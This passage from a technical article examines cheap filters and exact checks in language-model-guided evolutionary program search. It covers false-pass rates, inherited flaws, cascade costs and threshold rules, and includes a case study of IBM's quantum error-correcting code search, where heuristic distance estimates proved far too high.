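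The best fix is therefore to rank candidates by a computed measure of what the user wants, if one exists. Otherwise, the user can treat small differences in the model's grades as ties and compare the leading candidates by reading them. In the example, only 16 candidates pass C, few enough for someone to read them all.

### Bad parents when the check runs only at the end

Many searches run the exact check only on the final candidates because it takes too long to run on all candidates. Every candidate they report still has P, by the intersection argument. But the 98 false passes stay in the archive during the search. If the search picks parents evenly from the 114 candidates that passed the filter, 86% of those parents are false passes.

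Avestimehr and colleagues derive this share in general. Let q be the share of good candidates among the proposals, r the share of good ones that pass, and δ the share of bad ones that pass. If none of the good candidates is a repeat, the bad share among those that pass is approximately:

δ(1 − q) / (rq + δ(1 − q)) = 0.098 / (0.016 + 0.098) ≈ 0.86

The share of bad candidates among those that pass the filter depends heavily on how rare good candidates are. To reduce that share to 50%, the filter's false-pass rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.6%. To reduce it to 10%, the false-pass rate would have to fall below 0.2%. As the search uses up the easy discoveries, new good candidates become rarer and the false-pass rate has to be even lower. If only five in 1,000 candidates were good, 96% of those that passed the original filter would be bad.

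An incorrect program can still be a useful parent, since one edit may turn a nearly correct program into a correct one. But Jain and colleagues found that an exact check at the end could not make up for leaving that check out of the search. In their docking experiment, random changes rather than a language model produced new controllers and certificates, and the search ranked them by simulated performance. The 20 runs started with 560 designs, 144 of them certified. When certification played no part in selection, the certified designs disappeared from the population after the first generation. None of the 10,120 new designs had a valid certificate, although 9,399 of them passed a numerical screen that took little compute.

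The researchers then reserved half the places among the retained designs for certified ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. This time, 515 of the 10,120 new designs had valid certificates.

One possible explanation is that the first search found good controllers but spoiled their certificates. To test this, Jain and colleagues looked for a new certificate for each of the 9,399 controllers and found one for only two of them. The same methods did certify controllers from the starting populations, so the search had probably moved into a region where certificates are much harder to find. The other controllers could still be safe, because a different kind of certificate might exist for them. The experiment covers only one task and one way of producing changes, but it is direct evidence that a check can influence what a search finds as well as what it reports.

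Running the exact check C in the loop, before a candidate enters the archive or at least before it becomes a parent, fixes this. In the example, this takes 114 exact checks per 1,000 proposals. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) made this change after its in-loop estimates of code quality proved too high.

A close approximation of the exact check may be enough during the search. In a task on controlling a spacecraft's orientation, Jain and colleagues checked certificates with ordinary floating-point arithmetic during the search and repeated the check exactly on each run's best design. Another compromise, used in the docking experiment, is to reserve only some of the places for candidates that pass, because a strict gate can leave a search with nothing to improve on. One classical optimiser in the docking study stopped early because almost all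 of its new designs lacked certificates and so gave it no direction.

### Comments that steer later proposals

Model feedback can also be a comment that goes into later prompts. Suppose a grading model writes that a merge sort is slow because it calls itself repeatedly, when the delay actually comes from loading. Later edits may then replace merge sort with other methods, although a faster-loading merge sort would have been the best routine. C tests every new routine correctly, but it never tests the faster-loading version because the search never proposes it.

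The intersection argument still holds for each batch of proposals. But the model's feedback changes which proposals are in the batch, and the exact check cannot restore the missing ones, even if it runs on every proposal in the loop.

The effect of feedback on a search varies. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) evolved programs for operators used in numerical simulation and varied the information that the language model received. When the model received the verifier's full measurements of earlier programs, 55.0% of new programs passed the final check. The pass rate was 26.7% when the model received only the structure of earlier programs, and 16.7% without an archive of earlier programs. Neither rate was significantly better than the 13.3% from random search. In the docking task, by contrast, Jain and colleagues detected no benefit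 from feedback for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose first proposals were already close to its final results. They did detect a benefit for GPT-5.6 Sol on a different task.

These experiments show that the contents of a prompt can greatly change how many candidates pass, but since the feedback came from computed results, they don't measure how much damage a wrong comment does.

The most direct fix is to base comments on computed facts, such as a failing input, the wrong output and the running time of each part. In the merge sort example, timing the parts separately would have contradicted the comment. A user who wants to include a model's opinions in the prompt can leave them out of some prompts and compare how many candidates pass C with and without them.

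Prompts without comments also keep alternatives available to the search. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, retraining can make one accepted item steadily more likely than an undiscovered alternative. If the odds in its favour grow by 10% a round, they grow 117-fold in 50 rounds, and the alternative may never appear. Pulling each update partway back to a fixed starting distribution limits the distortion. AlphaEvolve changes its archive and prompts during a search but not its language models, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Reserving a share of prompts for the original program, with no comments, would be a rough equivalent, but it would not remove bad candidates from the archive.

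### Why independent errors are the easy case

In the worked example, the filter has a false-pass rate of 10%. That rate stays the same over a whole search only if the filter's errors are independent, meaning that an error on a parent does not change the probability of errors on its descendants. In program search, a child inherits most of its parent's code, including any flaw the filter missed.

To see the difference, suppose the example runs for three generations of 1,000 candidates, with the filter as the only test in the loop. Half of each new generation inherits the quality of randomly chosen parents, and the other half resembles the first generation. In one version, every bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing, whatever its parent was like. In the other, 80 of the original 980 bad candidates share a flaw that the filter cannot detect, so all 80 pass. The filter passes only 2% of the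 other 900, or 18, so 98 bad candidates pass in the first generation, the same number as expected in the first version.

| Generation | False-pass rate, independent errors | Bad share of possible parents | False-pass rate, inherited flaw | Bad share of possible parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 86% | 10% | 86% |
| 2 | 10% | 59% | 44% | 86% |
| 3 | 10% | 31% | 51% | 88% |

With independent errors, even this poor filter gradually improves the population, because good candidates pass eight times as often as bad ones. With the inherited flaw, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 51%, although the filter is unchanged. Testing the filter on the first generation would have given the same result in both versions.

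Real searches can do worse than this, because they select parents for high scores rather than at random. Among bad candidates, the highest scorers are the ones the filter overrates most, so the search produces more like them. Wang and colleagues expect strong optimisation to push a system into an evaluator's blind spots when exploiting them is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task well. With an exact check in the loop, a flawed candidate that fails C never becomes a parent, so its flaw isn't passed on and only wastes some exact checks.

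Different stages can also make the same errors. Two learned gates that each pass 10% of the 980 bad candidates would together pass about 10 if their errors were independent, but 98 if they made the same errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for economic theory, describes an extreme case in which the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it both accept the same flawed step, so the error goes undetected. An exact check of the proof would not accept that step.

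Even independent errors can mislead a search that stores scores. If 100 equally good candidates each get a score with random error, the highest score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Xiaomeng Li, 2026) studies this bias in searches that score a program once, on a random sample of tasks, and keep the result. In one exploratory run, the stored score overstated the program's true quality by up to three times the improvement in quality from using a larger sample. Scoring the parent again alongside each new candidate removes the bias but doubles the number of evaluations. In Li's simulations, searches that stored scores still found better candidates than searches that rescored the parent, given the same number of evaluations.

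If C takes too long to run during the search, statistics can provide a weaker guarantee. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) covers a verifier that is reliable on isolated candidates but accepts more and more bad ones as a generator adapts to it. The method uses records of earlier runs, in which the true quality of every candidate must be known, to turn the verifier's recent scores into a number E whose average is at most 1 for bad candidates. The search accepts a candidate only when E is large. If the user allows an expected bad share of 10% and spreads this allowance evenly over 20 rounds, a candidate accepted on its own needs an E of at least 200, while two candidates can be accepted together if each reaches 100. Such thresholds can be too strict in practice, so the method also relaxes them where the earlier runs justify it.

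The guarantee holds no matter how proposals depend on earlier results in the same run, so errors within a run don't have to be independent. But the new run must come from the same process as the recorded ones. A user who switches to a stronger language model or rewrites the prompt has to replace the old records by running the exact check on complete searches.

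## How much computing does early filtering save, and what does it throw away?

Early filtering saves computing time but discards some good candidates, which a later exact check cannot recover. The time saved is easy to calculate, but the loss is harder to measure because discarded candidates never get the full score that would reveal the mistake.

### The cost of an average candidate

Suppose a cascade has three stages that cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ per candidate. A share p₁ of all candidates passes the first stage, and a share p₂ of those passes the second. Every candidate runs the first stage, but only some run the others, so the expected cost per candidate is:

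c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

If the stages take 2, 45 and 600 seconds, and the pass rates are 70% and 5%, this comes to:

2 + 0.7 × 45 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 600 = 2 + 31.5 + 21 = 54.5 seconds

Running the last test on every candidate would take 600 seconds per candidate, about 11 times as long as with the filters. In a week, one machine could test about 11,000 candidates with the filters, instead of about 1,000.

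In this example, the 45-second stage takes more total time than the 600-second one because 70% of candidates reach it and only 3.5% reach the last. A stricter first filter would therefore help more than a faster final test. If it passed 35% of candidates and p₂ stayed at 5%, the average time per candidate would fall to about 28 seconds. But the second stage might have rejected all the extra candidates anyway, in which case p₂ would rise to 10% and the average would fall only to about 39 seconds.

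### The cost of a good candidate

A filter that rejected everything would have the lowest cost per candidate, so the calculation also needs the number of good candidates found. Let g be the share of proposals that are good and s the share of good candidates that survive every filter. The cost per good candidate found is then:

(c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃) / (g × s)

If 1% of proposals are good and 60% of those survive, the cascade takes 54.5 / 0.006 seconds, or about 2.5 hours, to find each good candidate. Full testing loses none of them but takes 600 / 0.01 seconds, or nearly 17 hours. The cascade therefore reduces the time per good candidate by a factor of 6.6, compared with a factor of 11 per proposal. It would still be faster per good candidate found even if it lost 90% of the good candidates.

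That makes sense only if one good candidate is worth about as much as another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, of which 95 refine a familiar method and five use a new one. One cascade keeps 57 of the 95 and three of the five. Another keeps 60 of the 95 and none of the five. Both have s = 60% and use the same amount of computing per good candidate, but the second will never find the new method, however long it runs. Neither figure shows this loss, which is the most important one if the new method could have led to the best program.

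An archive that preserves variety cannot keep programs that an earlier filter removes. *SPECEVO* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a MAP-Elites-style archive to keep lower-scoring programs that differ from the leaders, but a program must have a score before the archive can keep it.

### What RLDiscover saved

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, evolved reinforcement learning algorithms, which are programs that train an agent, such as a simulated robot, through rewards. To score a candidate, the system has to train an agent with it, and the result can change with the random seed. The cascade starts with a short training run and gives longer runs to the most promising programs. These are the averages per search on six locomotion tasks:

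| Training given to each candidate | Candidates | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 steps, one seed | 230 | 37 |
| 200,000 steps, two seeds | about 18 | 21 |
| 1 million steps, three seeds | 5 | 29 |

The short run removed 92% of the candidates, and the whole cascade used about 87 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that fully training all 230 would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours, or 15 times as much. They multiplied 230 by 5.8 GPU-hours, the average for a full evaluation, and did not run the search itself.

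A more realistic alternative to using 1,330 GPU-hours is to use 87 on full training for fewer programs. Li and colleagues also tested this. On tasks that started from SAC, an established learning algorithm, 87 GPU-hours covered 13 candidates. The winning programs had an average normalised score of 0.700 across four SAC tasks, compared with 0.784 for the complete system and 0.728 for a search that used only the short run.

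The cascade may not explain these gaps, because the simpler searches also lacked two other parts of the system. On both tasks that started from PPO, another established algorithm, fully training fewer candidates produced better results than the complete system. Li and colleagues claim that the cascade has an advantage only on SAC, and they consider the evidence for greater efficiency stronger than the evidence for better final programs.

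### Agreement among the best candidates

A filter has to keep the programs that would have scored highest, even if it doesn't predict their final scores exactly. Li and colleagues compared the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put candidates in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the final score was 0.73 for the short run and 0.80 for the medium one.

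The figures come from 466 candidates with scores from all three stages. Since the cascade gives full training only to candidates that did well earlier, all 466 had probably passed the earlier stages. A good program that the short run rejected would have no final score, so it could not lower the correlation.

The sample also mixes tasks with different typical scores, which can produce a high correlation by itself. For example, a sample might have ten programs for an easy task and ten for a hard one. If every program for the easy task outscores every program for the hard one on both tests, the expected correlation is 0.75 even when the order within each task is random. Li and colleagues acknowledge that much of their correlation of 0.73 comes from differences between tasks, and they do not claim that the short run ranks programs reliably.

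Even a high correlation within one task would not guarantee that the filter keeps the best program. Suppose the filter ranks 100 candidates in the right order, except that it puts the best one last. The rank correlation is still 0.94, but the filter will discard the best candidate if it discards any. A more useful measure is the share of the true top five or ten that the filter passes. Li and colleagues don't report this share.

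They do note that their filter loses algorithms that learn slowly at first but perform well in the end. A short run will rank such an algorithm low with almost any seed. Other losses depend on chance. On a task where a robot arm must pick up and place an object, one evolved program had returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different seeds, even after full training. Testing it with only one of those seeds would have made it look like a failure two times out of three. Repeating the short run with more seeds could save this program but not a slow learner.

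### Filtering compared with other uses of the same budget

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a cascade with several alternatives. An agent scaffold is a program that organises a language model's calls, memory and tools. The full test ran each scaffold on 300 items from one of four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks require reasoning over text, and the fourth tests whether a model follows instructions.

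Each search made 80 proposals, and the researchers ran every strategy three times per benchmark in each of two evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. They then scored the selected scaffolds on separate test items. The strategies were:

- full evaluation, which tests every scaffold on all 300 items;
- a random subset, which tests each scaffold on half of the items, chosen at random;
- a cascade, which tests each scaffold on 20% of the items and promotes those that meet a top-quarter threshold to the full test;
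- successive halving, which gives the search no scores but afterwards tests all the scaffolds on more and more items, keeping fewer each time;
- EvalAlloc, the researchers' own method, which combines a small test during the search with successive halving at the end;
- no evaluation, which returns the last valid scaffold.

The table shows average test scores over the four benchmarks, and computing use as a percentage of what it would take to test every proposal on all 300 items. Full evaluation can use less than 100% because scaffolds that fail to run use no computing.

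| Strategy | ShinkaEvolve score | ShinkaEvolve cost | AdaEvolve score | AdaEvolve cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |
| Successive halving | 0.678 | 22.0% | 0.640 | 23.1% |
| Random subset | 0.691 | 42.4% | 0.689 | 49.3% |
| Cascade | 0.695 | 46.6% | 0.701 | 56.0% |
| Full evaluation | 0.697 | 84.4% | 0.709 | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 43.8% | 0.723 | 46.4% |

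The cascade scored within a percentage point of full evaluation at little more than half the cost, and it scored higher in five of the eight combinations of benchmark and system. Its lower average with AdaEvolve comes mostly from DROP, where it scored 0.820 against 0.884 for full evaluation. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 0.11 for the cascade, so three runs per combination are too few to rule out a moderate loss or gain. The cascade scored only slightly higher than the random subset and cost more.

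The cascade used more computing than its design suggests. Testing every scaffold on 20% of the items, and a quarter of the scaffolds on the rest, should take 40% of the computing needed for full evaluation. In both systems, Luo and colleagues measured about 55% of what full evaluation actually used. The cascade must therefore have promoted roughly 35% to 46% of the scaffolds, depending on whether it reused the results of the first test.

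Counting tests can also overstate the saving. With ShinkaEvolve, the cascade ran 55% as many tests as full evaluation but used 66% as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per item, so testing a survivor took more tokens than testing a typical candidate. In the cost formula, c₃ should therefore be the cost of the last stage for a typical survivor. This gap did not appear with AdaEvolve, where one set of full-evaluation runs used unusually many tokens.

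EvalAlloc tests the first ten valid scaffolds on all 300 items, then identifies the items that some scaffolds get right and others get wrong. An item that all the scaffolds get right, or all get wrong, gives no information about which is better. Each later scaffold runs on the same 54 informative items, plus six chosen separately. A statistical model predicts its results on the other 240, so its score can be compared with those of the first ten. When the search ends, successive halving starts again from all the valid scaffolds, so those with low early scores can still be selected.

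Using the same items makes it easier to tell similar candidates apart. If each scaffold runs on k items, the variance of the difference between two average scores is:

(σ_a² + σ_b² − 2σ_ab) / k

Here σ_a² and σ_b² are the variances of the two scaffolds' results across items, and σ_ab is their covariance, which is positive when both tend to succeed on the same items. With separate random items, the covariance term is zero. Suppose both scaffolds get 70% of items right and the correlation between their results is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is about 8.4 percentage points if each scaffold runs on 60 separate items, and about 3.7 points if both run on the same 60. A user can get this improvement from a low-compute filter without running more tests.

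Luo and colleagues also used 24 fully evaluated searches to simulate how well different small tests would rank pairs of scaffolds whose full scores differed by at most three percentage points. EvalAlloc's kind of test put 73% of these pairs in the right order, so it was wrong about more than a quarter of them. Separate random items got 63% right, and guessing would get 50%.

The simulations also confirm that a good overall correlation isn't enough to choose the archive well. When Luo and colleagues replaced the model's scores with plain averages, the rank correlation barely changed, from 0.862 to 0.865, but the quality lost by choosing the wrong ten scaffolds for the archive more than doubled, from 0.0043 to 0.0102. Plain averages distorted the archive because they treated scores on the informative items as comparable with the first ten scaffolds' scores on all 300 items.

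EvalAlloc scored higher than full evaluation in all eight combinations, although some of the differences were tiny. In an experiment with ShinkaEvolve, leaving out the final round of testing lowered the average score from 0.708 to 0.691 and the cost from 43.8% to 27.4%. Replacing the informative items with random ones lowered the score further, to 0.679. These results suggest that a small test can guide a search well enough if the user saves some of the budget for choosing the winner.

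### Where to put the threshold

A fixed cut-off is the simplest rule, but its pass rate changes as the search improves. Suppose filter scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their average rises from 50 in the first batch to 60 in the second and 70 in the third. A cut-off of 58.4 passes 20% of the first batch, 56% of the second and 88% of the third, so the cascade saves less computing with each batch unless someone raises the cut-off. A cut-off high enough to pass only 20% of the third batch would have rejected almost all of the first, leaving the search with very few candidates to improve.

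In *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a relative threshold instead. They evolve the parts of a method for planning delivery routes, which repeatedly removes some stops and puts them back in better places. Each new part first runs for 500 iterations on small problems. It goes on to 1,000 iterations on the full set only if its result ranks in the top 20% of all earlier candidates in that search.

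Under this rule, more than 20% of new candidates can pass. In the example, even if the threshold is updated before each batch, 56% of the second batch passes because it is compared with weaker candidates from the first. The threshold then rises to about 64.5, and 71% of the third batch passes. If Luo and colleagues' cascade also compared new scaffolds with old ones, this could explain why it promoted more than a quarter of them, though ties at the threshold could have the same effect. When a search stops improving, the relative rule passes about 20% again, even if none of the new candidates is good.

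Yu and colleagues justify the early test by citing another study's evidence that early behaviour strongly predicts final quality. That evidence doesn't measure how many good parts their own filter rejects. Their system has a MAP-Elites archive to preserve variety, but it doesn't calculate the features that determine a candidate's place in the archive until the second stage. A part that ranks just outside the top 20% therefore can't enter the archive, even if it would have been the only one of its kind there.

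In each round, RLDiscover gives a medium run to the program with the highest short-run score. It also gives one to any other program whose short-run score beats that of the current leader among programs that have already had a medium run. Each search is limited to 30 medium runs. The best program in a weak round still gets a longer test, but a program that learns slowly is unlikely to have the highest short-run score.

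*BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that depends on both the quick and the slow test. It evolves rules for solvers of optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a solver first ignores this requirement. If a variable comes out as 3.4, the solver can split the problem into one version where it is at most 3 and another where it is at least 4. A branching rule decides which variable to split on, and a good choice can greatly reduce the remaining work.

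The quick test measures how often a new rule makes the same choice as strong branching, an accurate but slow method, in 1,000 recorded decisions. The full test runs the solver with the new rule on 20 problems, for up to 60 seconds each on the standard benchmarks. Rules that have had the full test form an elite group. A new rule gets the full test and joins the group if its quick-test score at least matches that of the elite rule that did worst on the full test.

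Suppose the elite group contains three rules:

| Rule | Agreement with strong branching | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5 seconds |
| B | 52% | 4 seconds |
| C | 57% | 6 seconds |

C is the slowest, so its 57% agreement rate is the threshold. A new rule, D, then agrees with strong branching 62% of the time but takes 7 seconds. D becomes the slowest, and the threshold rises to 62%. The filter would now reject new rules with the same agreement rates as A and B, the two fastest. In the published procedure, elite rules stay in the group, so the threshold can rise but never fall. It rises when a rule with a higher agreement rate turns out to be the slowest so far. The filter therefore becomes stricter about agreement in response to evidence that agreement is a misleading measure.

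Zhang and colleagues keep the slow test because even perfect imitation of strong branching would not guarantee a fast solver. Strong branching looks only one step ahead, so its choices may not be best for the whole problem. The recorded decisions also cover only situations that strong branching reached, and a new rule leads the solver into different ones. Two other systems that relied on the imitation score alone did about as well as BiFE on most benchmarks but much worse on others. On a problem about choosing unconnected points in a network, a rule from one of these systems took 22.6 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for BiFE's rule.

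The researchers also removed the early filter and gave every rule the time-consuming test, with the same population size and number of generations. Designing the rules then took 1.7 to more than 9.2 times as long, depending on the benchmark. These savings were measured, unlike RLDiscover's factor of 15. The resulting rules were no better, and average solving times on the four standard benchmarks were 1% to 5% longer than with the filter. Zhang and colleagues do not consider these differences significant. The filter may still have rejected good rules, but any such losses did not noticeably worsen the final results.

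These studies used different tasks and filters, so their results can't settle which threshold rule loses the fewest good candidates.

### How to measure false rejections

A user can estimate how many good candidates a filter loses by fully testing a random sample of its rejects. Testing only the rejects just below the threshold would miss unusual candidates that the filter scored very low.

Suppose a filter passes 100 of 1,000 candidates, and full tests show that 12 of the 100 are good. The user then runs full tests on a random 60 of the 900 rejected candidates and finds one good one. That rate suggests that the filter rejected about 15 good candidates, so it would have kept only 12 of about 27, or 44%, of the good candidates.

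This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of good candidates among the rejects runs from 0.04% to 8.9%. Since the sample contained one good candidate, the filter could have discarded anywhere from one to about 80 in total. It may have kept more than 90% of the good candidates or as few as 13%. Even if none of the 60 sampled rejects had been good, the filter could still have discarded more than 40 good candidates, over three times as many as the search found.

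A larger sample narrows the range but uses up the computing time the filter saved. If the filter had rejected five good candidates, the user would have to test about 400 of the 900 rejects to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Promoting a small share of rejects throughout a long search, or combining samples from several searches that use the same filter, takes less computing. In the earlier three-stage example, sending 2% of all rejected candidates to the 600-second test would add about 12 seconds to the average of 54.5 seconds per candidate. The cascade would still use only about one-ninth of the computing time of full testing.

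The user can also promote candidates near the threshold more often, as long as each candidate's chance of promotion is known. Suppose 100 of the 900 rejects are near the threshold and have a 30% chance of promotion, while the other 800 have a 3.75% chance. This again gives about 60 tests. Each good candidate in the sample counts as one divided by its chance of promotion, which is about 3 for one near the threshold and 27 for one further away. The estimate is more precise if most of the losses are near the threshold, but less precise for candidates with very low scores, where the filter may have rejected something unusual.

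None of the four cascades described here promotes a random sample of rejected candidates. RLDiscover reserves an extra place for the best program in each round, but the short run chooses that program, so it isn't a random sample. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring what the filter throws away by running the search without it, but they compare the final rules and don't count the good candidates that the filter rejected.

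Luo and colleagues have better data than a random sample could provide, because their 24 fully evaluated searches include complete scores for up to about 1,900 scaffolds. They used these records to compare small tests but did not report how many of the best scaffolds the cascade would have rejected. Applying the cascade's threshold to the same records would give that number, but it would not show which scaffolds the language model would have proposed next if the cascade had been running.

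## What happens when search optimises an unreliable cheap estimate?

The search moves towards candidates that the estimate overrates, because those candidates become parents and pass on their flaws. This happened in IBM's 2026 search for quantum error-correcting codes. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* describes the search and compares the estimates that guided it with exact values.

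### What makes a quantum code good

Qubits in a quantum computer pick up errors easily, so engineers encode the data of k qubits in n physical qubits, where n is larger than k. A simpler code for ordinary bits stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two bits flip, the copies disagree, which reveals the error. If all three flip, 000 becomes 111 and the error goes unnoticed. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can change the data unnoticed, which is 3 here. Schneider and Nachmani (2026), in *Distance Prediction for Quantum Codes*, explain that a code detects every error on fewer than d qubits and corrects every error on up to (d − 1)/2 of them. A code with d = 2 therefore can't correct even a single error.

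Researchers write these numbers as [n, k, d]. They want large k and d and small n. These goals conflict, so the IBM search scored codes by a figure of merit, k·d²/n. A common benchmark, the "gross code" [144, 12, 12], has a figure of merit of 12 × 12²/144 = 12.

A computer can find k quickly and exactly with linear algebra. The distance is much harder to compute, because the number of possible errors grows exponentially with n and no known method is fast for every code.

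IBM searched a family of codes, each defined by two short polynomials, A and B, and the dimensions of a grid. Each candidate was a program that writes these polynomials for a grid of any size, so one program can produce codes of several sizes. Over five campaigns, language models edited the programs in about 1,650 rounds, and the system screened about 200,000 codes. This took about 140 hours and cost about US$400 in model fees.

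### The stages and their costs

A two-second screen computed k on two small grids and discarded about 30% of the edited programs because they produced no codes on those grids that could store data.

The remaining programs then produced codes with n = 144, 288 or 360. For each grid, the system picked ten codes with varied values of k and estimated their distances with a randomised decoder called BP-OSD. Each trial randomly picks one way the stored data could change and looks for an error on few qubits that would cause it. The estimate is the size of the smallest error found in any trial. If the decoder finds a harmful error on 24 qubits, the distance is at most 24, but it may be less because the decoder may have missed a smaller error. Each code got 1,000 trials, plus another 1,500 if its figure of merit reached 6. This stage took 30 to 60 seconds.

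The exact method, mixed-integer linear programming, uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest harmful error and prove that no smaller one exists. It took about ten minutes per code, so running it on all 200,000 codes one after another would have taken nearly four years. In the first three campaigns, the researchers used it only after the search had ended.

BP-OSD, the stage that failed, is a heuristic with fixed rules, not a model trained on data. *Distance-Finding Algorithms for Quantum Codes and Circuits*, a 2026 benchmark, notes that heuristics give an upper bound relatively quickly but don't guarantee that nothing smaller exists.

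### How wrong the distances were

The first three campaigns produced 154 code representations, some of which describe the same code with different polynomials. The researchers gave each one 150,000 trials with three decoder settings. Running more trials lowered the upper bound for 147 of the 154, and the average revision was about 8.4. The exact solver then showed that some of the revised distances were still up to 12 times too high.

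| n and k | Estimated d after 150,000 trials | Exact d | Figure of merit from the estimate | True figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 and 12 (gross code) | 12 | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 288 and 16 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 144 and 24 | 12 | 6 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| 144 and 32 | 14 | 2 | 43.6 | 0.9 |
| 360 and 40 | 24 | 2 | 64.0 | 0.4 |

For the last code, the estimated distance gives a figure of merit of 40 × 24²/360 = 64, more than five times the gross code's, while the true distance gives 40 × 2²/360 = 0.44. Because the formula squares d, a 12-fold error in the distance becomes a 144-fold error in the figure of merit. Ranking these five codes by the estimate puts the two worst at the top.

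The decoder did badly on codes with a high k relative to n. The researchers explain that such codes have a very large space of harmful errors, in which small ones are rare. With k = 12, a given type of error can change the stored data in 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 ways, so a few thousand trials can sample most of them. With k = 40, there are more than a trillion ways. The figure of merit also increases with k, so high-k codes gained from both k itself and their overestimated distance.

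Early in the search, the programs converged on codes in which A and B are the same polynomial. These codes can have a very high k, but they are almost useless. Each has two matching halves, and any check that covers a qubit in one half also covers its partner in the other. If both partners have the same error, the errors cancel in every check. The researchers proved that every such code that stores any data has d = 2.

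One of these codes, with n = 144 and k = 32, has 72 harmful errors that affect only two qubits. The exact solver finds d = 2 in under a second. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how long BP-OSD missed these errors. Its preliminaries section reports a bound of 14 after 1.5 million trials, while its detailed results report 14 after 150,000 trials and 2 after 1.5 million, with only one batch of trials in 30 succeeding. Even on the second account, if that batch contained a single successful trial, the 2,500 trials available during the search would have had less than a 0.2% chance of finding one of these errors.

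Weak codes made up much of the output. Of the 154 representations, 87 came from a family in which A uses only one variable and B only the other. Those 87 reduced to 12 distinct codes, all with a distance of 2 or 4. The IBM researchers concluded that the first three campaigns had in effect optimised k alone.

The searches also found some good codes, such as [288, 16, 12]. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional genetic algorithm that edited the same kind of program but was scored only on k. Its total k over eight grids was 1,037, compared with 704 for the language models' best program, but the codes it converged on had distances of at most 2. The distance estimates may therefore have given the language-model search some useful guidance. The difference could also come from the kinds of edits that language models make, or from the larger number of codes that their search evaluated.

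### Why the trust filter missed the bad codes

In the first four campaigns, the researchers used a trust filter to guard against implausible distances. The filter divided the estimated distance by √n. A code got full credit up to a ratio of 1.3 and none from 2.0 upwards, with partial credit in between. At n = 360, these limits correspond to distances of about 24.7 and 37.9.

The [360, 40, 2] code had an estimated distance of 24 and a ratio of 1.26, so it got full credit. Its true ratio was 0.11. The filter used the same faulty estimate as the score, so it could catch an overestimate only if the number was implausibly high for any code. An estimate of 24 was plausible because the best published code of that size also has an upper bound of 24.

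A second check has to use information that the first one lacks. Comparing A with B would have exposed the first trap immediately. Running the exact solver for a few seconds before the decoder would have caught more, probably including most of the worst codes, and would have taken less time than the decoder did. Proving that a code has no small harmful error takes roughly ten minutes, but finding one in a bad code is often much quicker. The solver needed less than a second for codes with d = 2 and only seconds to settle the one-variable codes with d = 4.

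### Exact distances inside the loop

From the fourth campaign on, the researchers computed distances with the solver during the search, but only for the top candidates. That campaign found 45 new distinct codes, including [288, 50, 8], which has a figure of merit of 11.1. BP-OSD would still have misjudged this code, because its distance estimate of 34 after 150,000 trials implies a figure of merit of about 201.

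The exact distances clearly corrected the scores, but it is uncertain how much they improved the search. The fourth campaign also allowed polynomials with four to six terms instead of three, sorted its archive by different features, used newer language models and made their output more random. No experiment separated the effects of these changes. The longer polynomials alone could explain some of the new codes, since [288, 50, 8] needs them. The fourth campaign took 92 hours for 300 rounds, and about 20 of those hours went to rechecking the best codes. The third took 21 hours for 500 rounds on a different computer.

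An exact solver gives an exact answer only if it finishes. In the fifth campaign, the researchers searched a related family of codes that takes the solver about four times as long. They limited the solver to between 15 and 60 seconds for each of the 2k problems that determine a distance. When the solver runs out of time, the smallest error it has found again gives only an upper bound on the distance. The researchers later reran 149 of these codes with limits of up to four hours per problem. The reruns lowered 33 of the distance estimates, one of them from 24 to 16, and proved the exact distance for 63 codes.

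The catalogue from this campaign still shows the effect. The researchers mark the codes with the six highest figures of merit, from 25.0 to 44.4, as only partially verified. They leave these codes out of their headline results, where the highest figure for this family is "at most 19.2".

The two-second screen may also have introduced a bias, even though it computes k exactly. It used 6 × 6 and 12 × 6 grids, whose sides are all divisible by 3. The best programs from the first three campaigns produced no usable codes on 16 × 9 and 18 × 8 grids, the only two of the eight larger grids with a side that isn't divisible by 3. The researchers suggest that the screen may be part of the reason, because it favoured programs built around that divisibility. The paper's list of limitations implies that the fourth campaign used the same screen. If so, the screen can't be the whole reason, because that campaign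 found [288, 50, 8] on an 18 × 8 grid.

### How much of a high score is error?

Selecting high scores also selects errors, even when a test is right on average. Let v be a candidate's true quality, e the error of the test, and u = v + e the observed score, each measured from its average over all candidates. Suppose that v and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_v² and σ_e². The expected error of a candidate with score u is then:

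E[e | u] = u·σ_e² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

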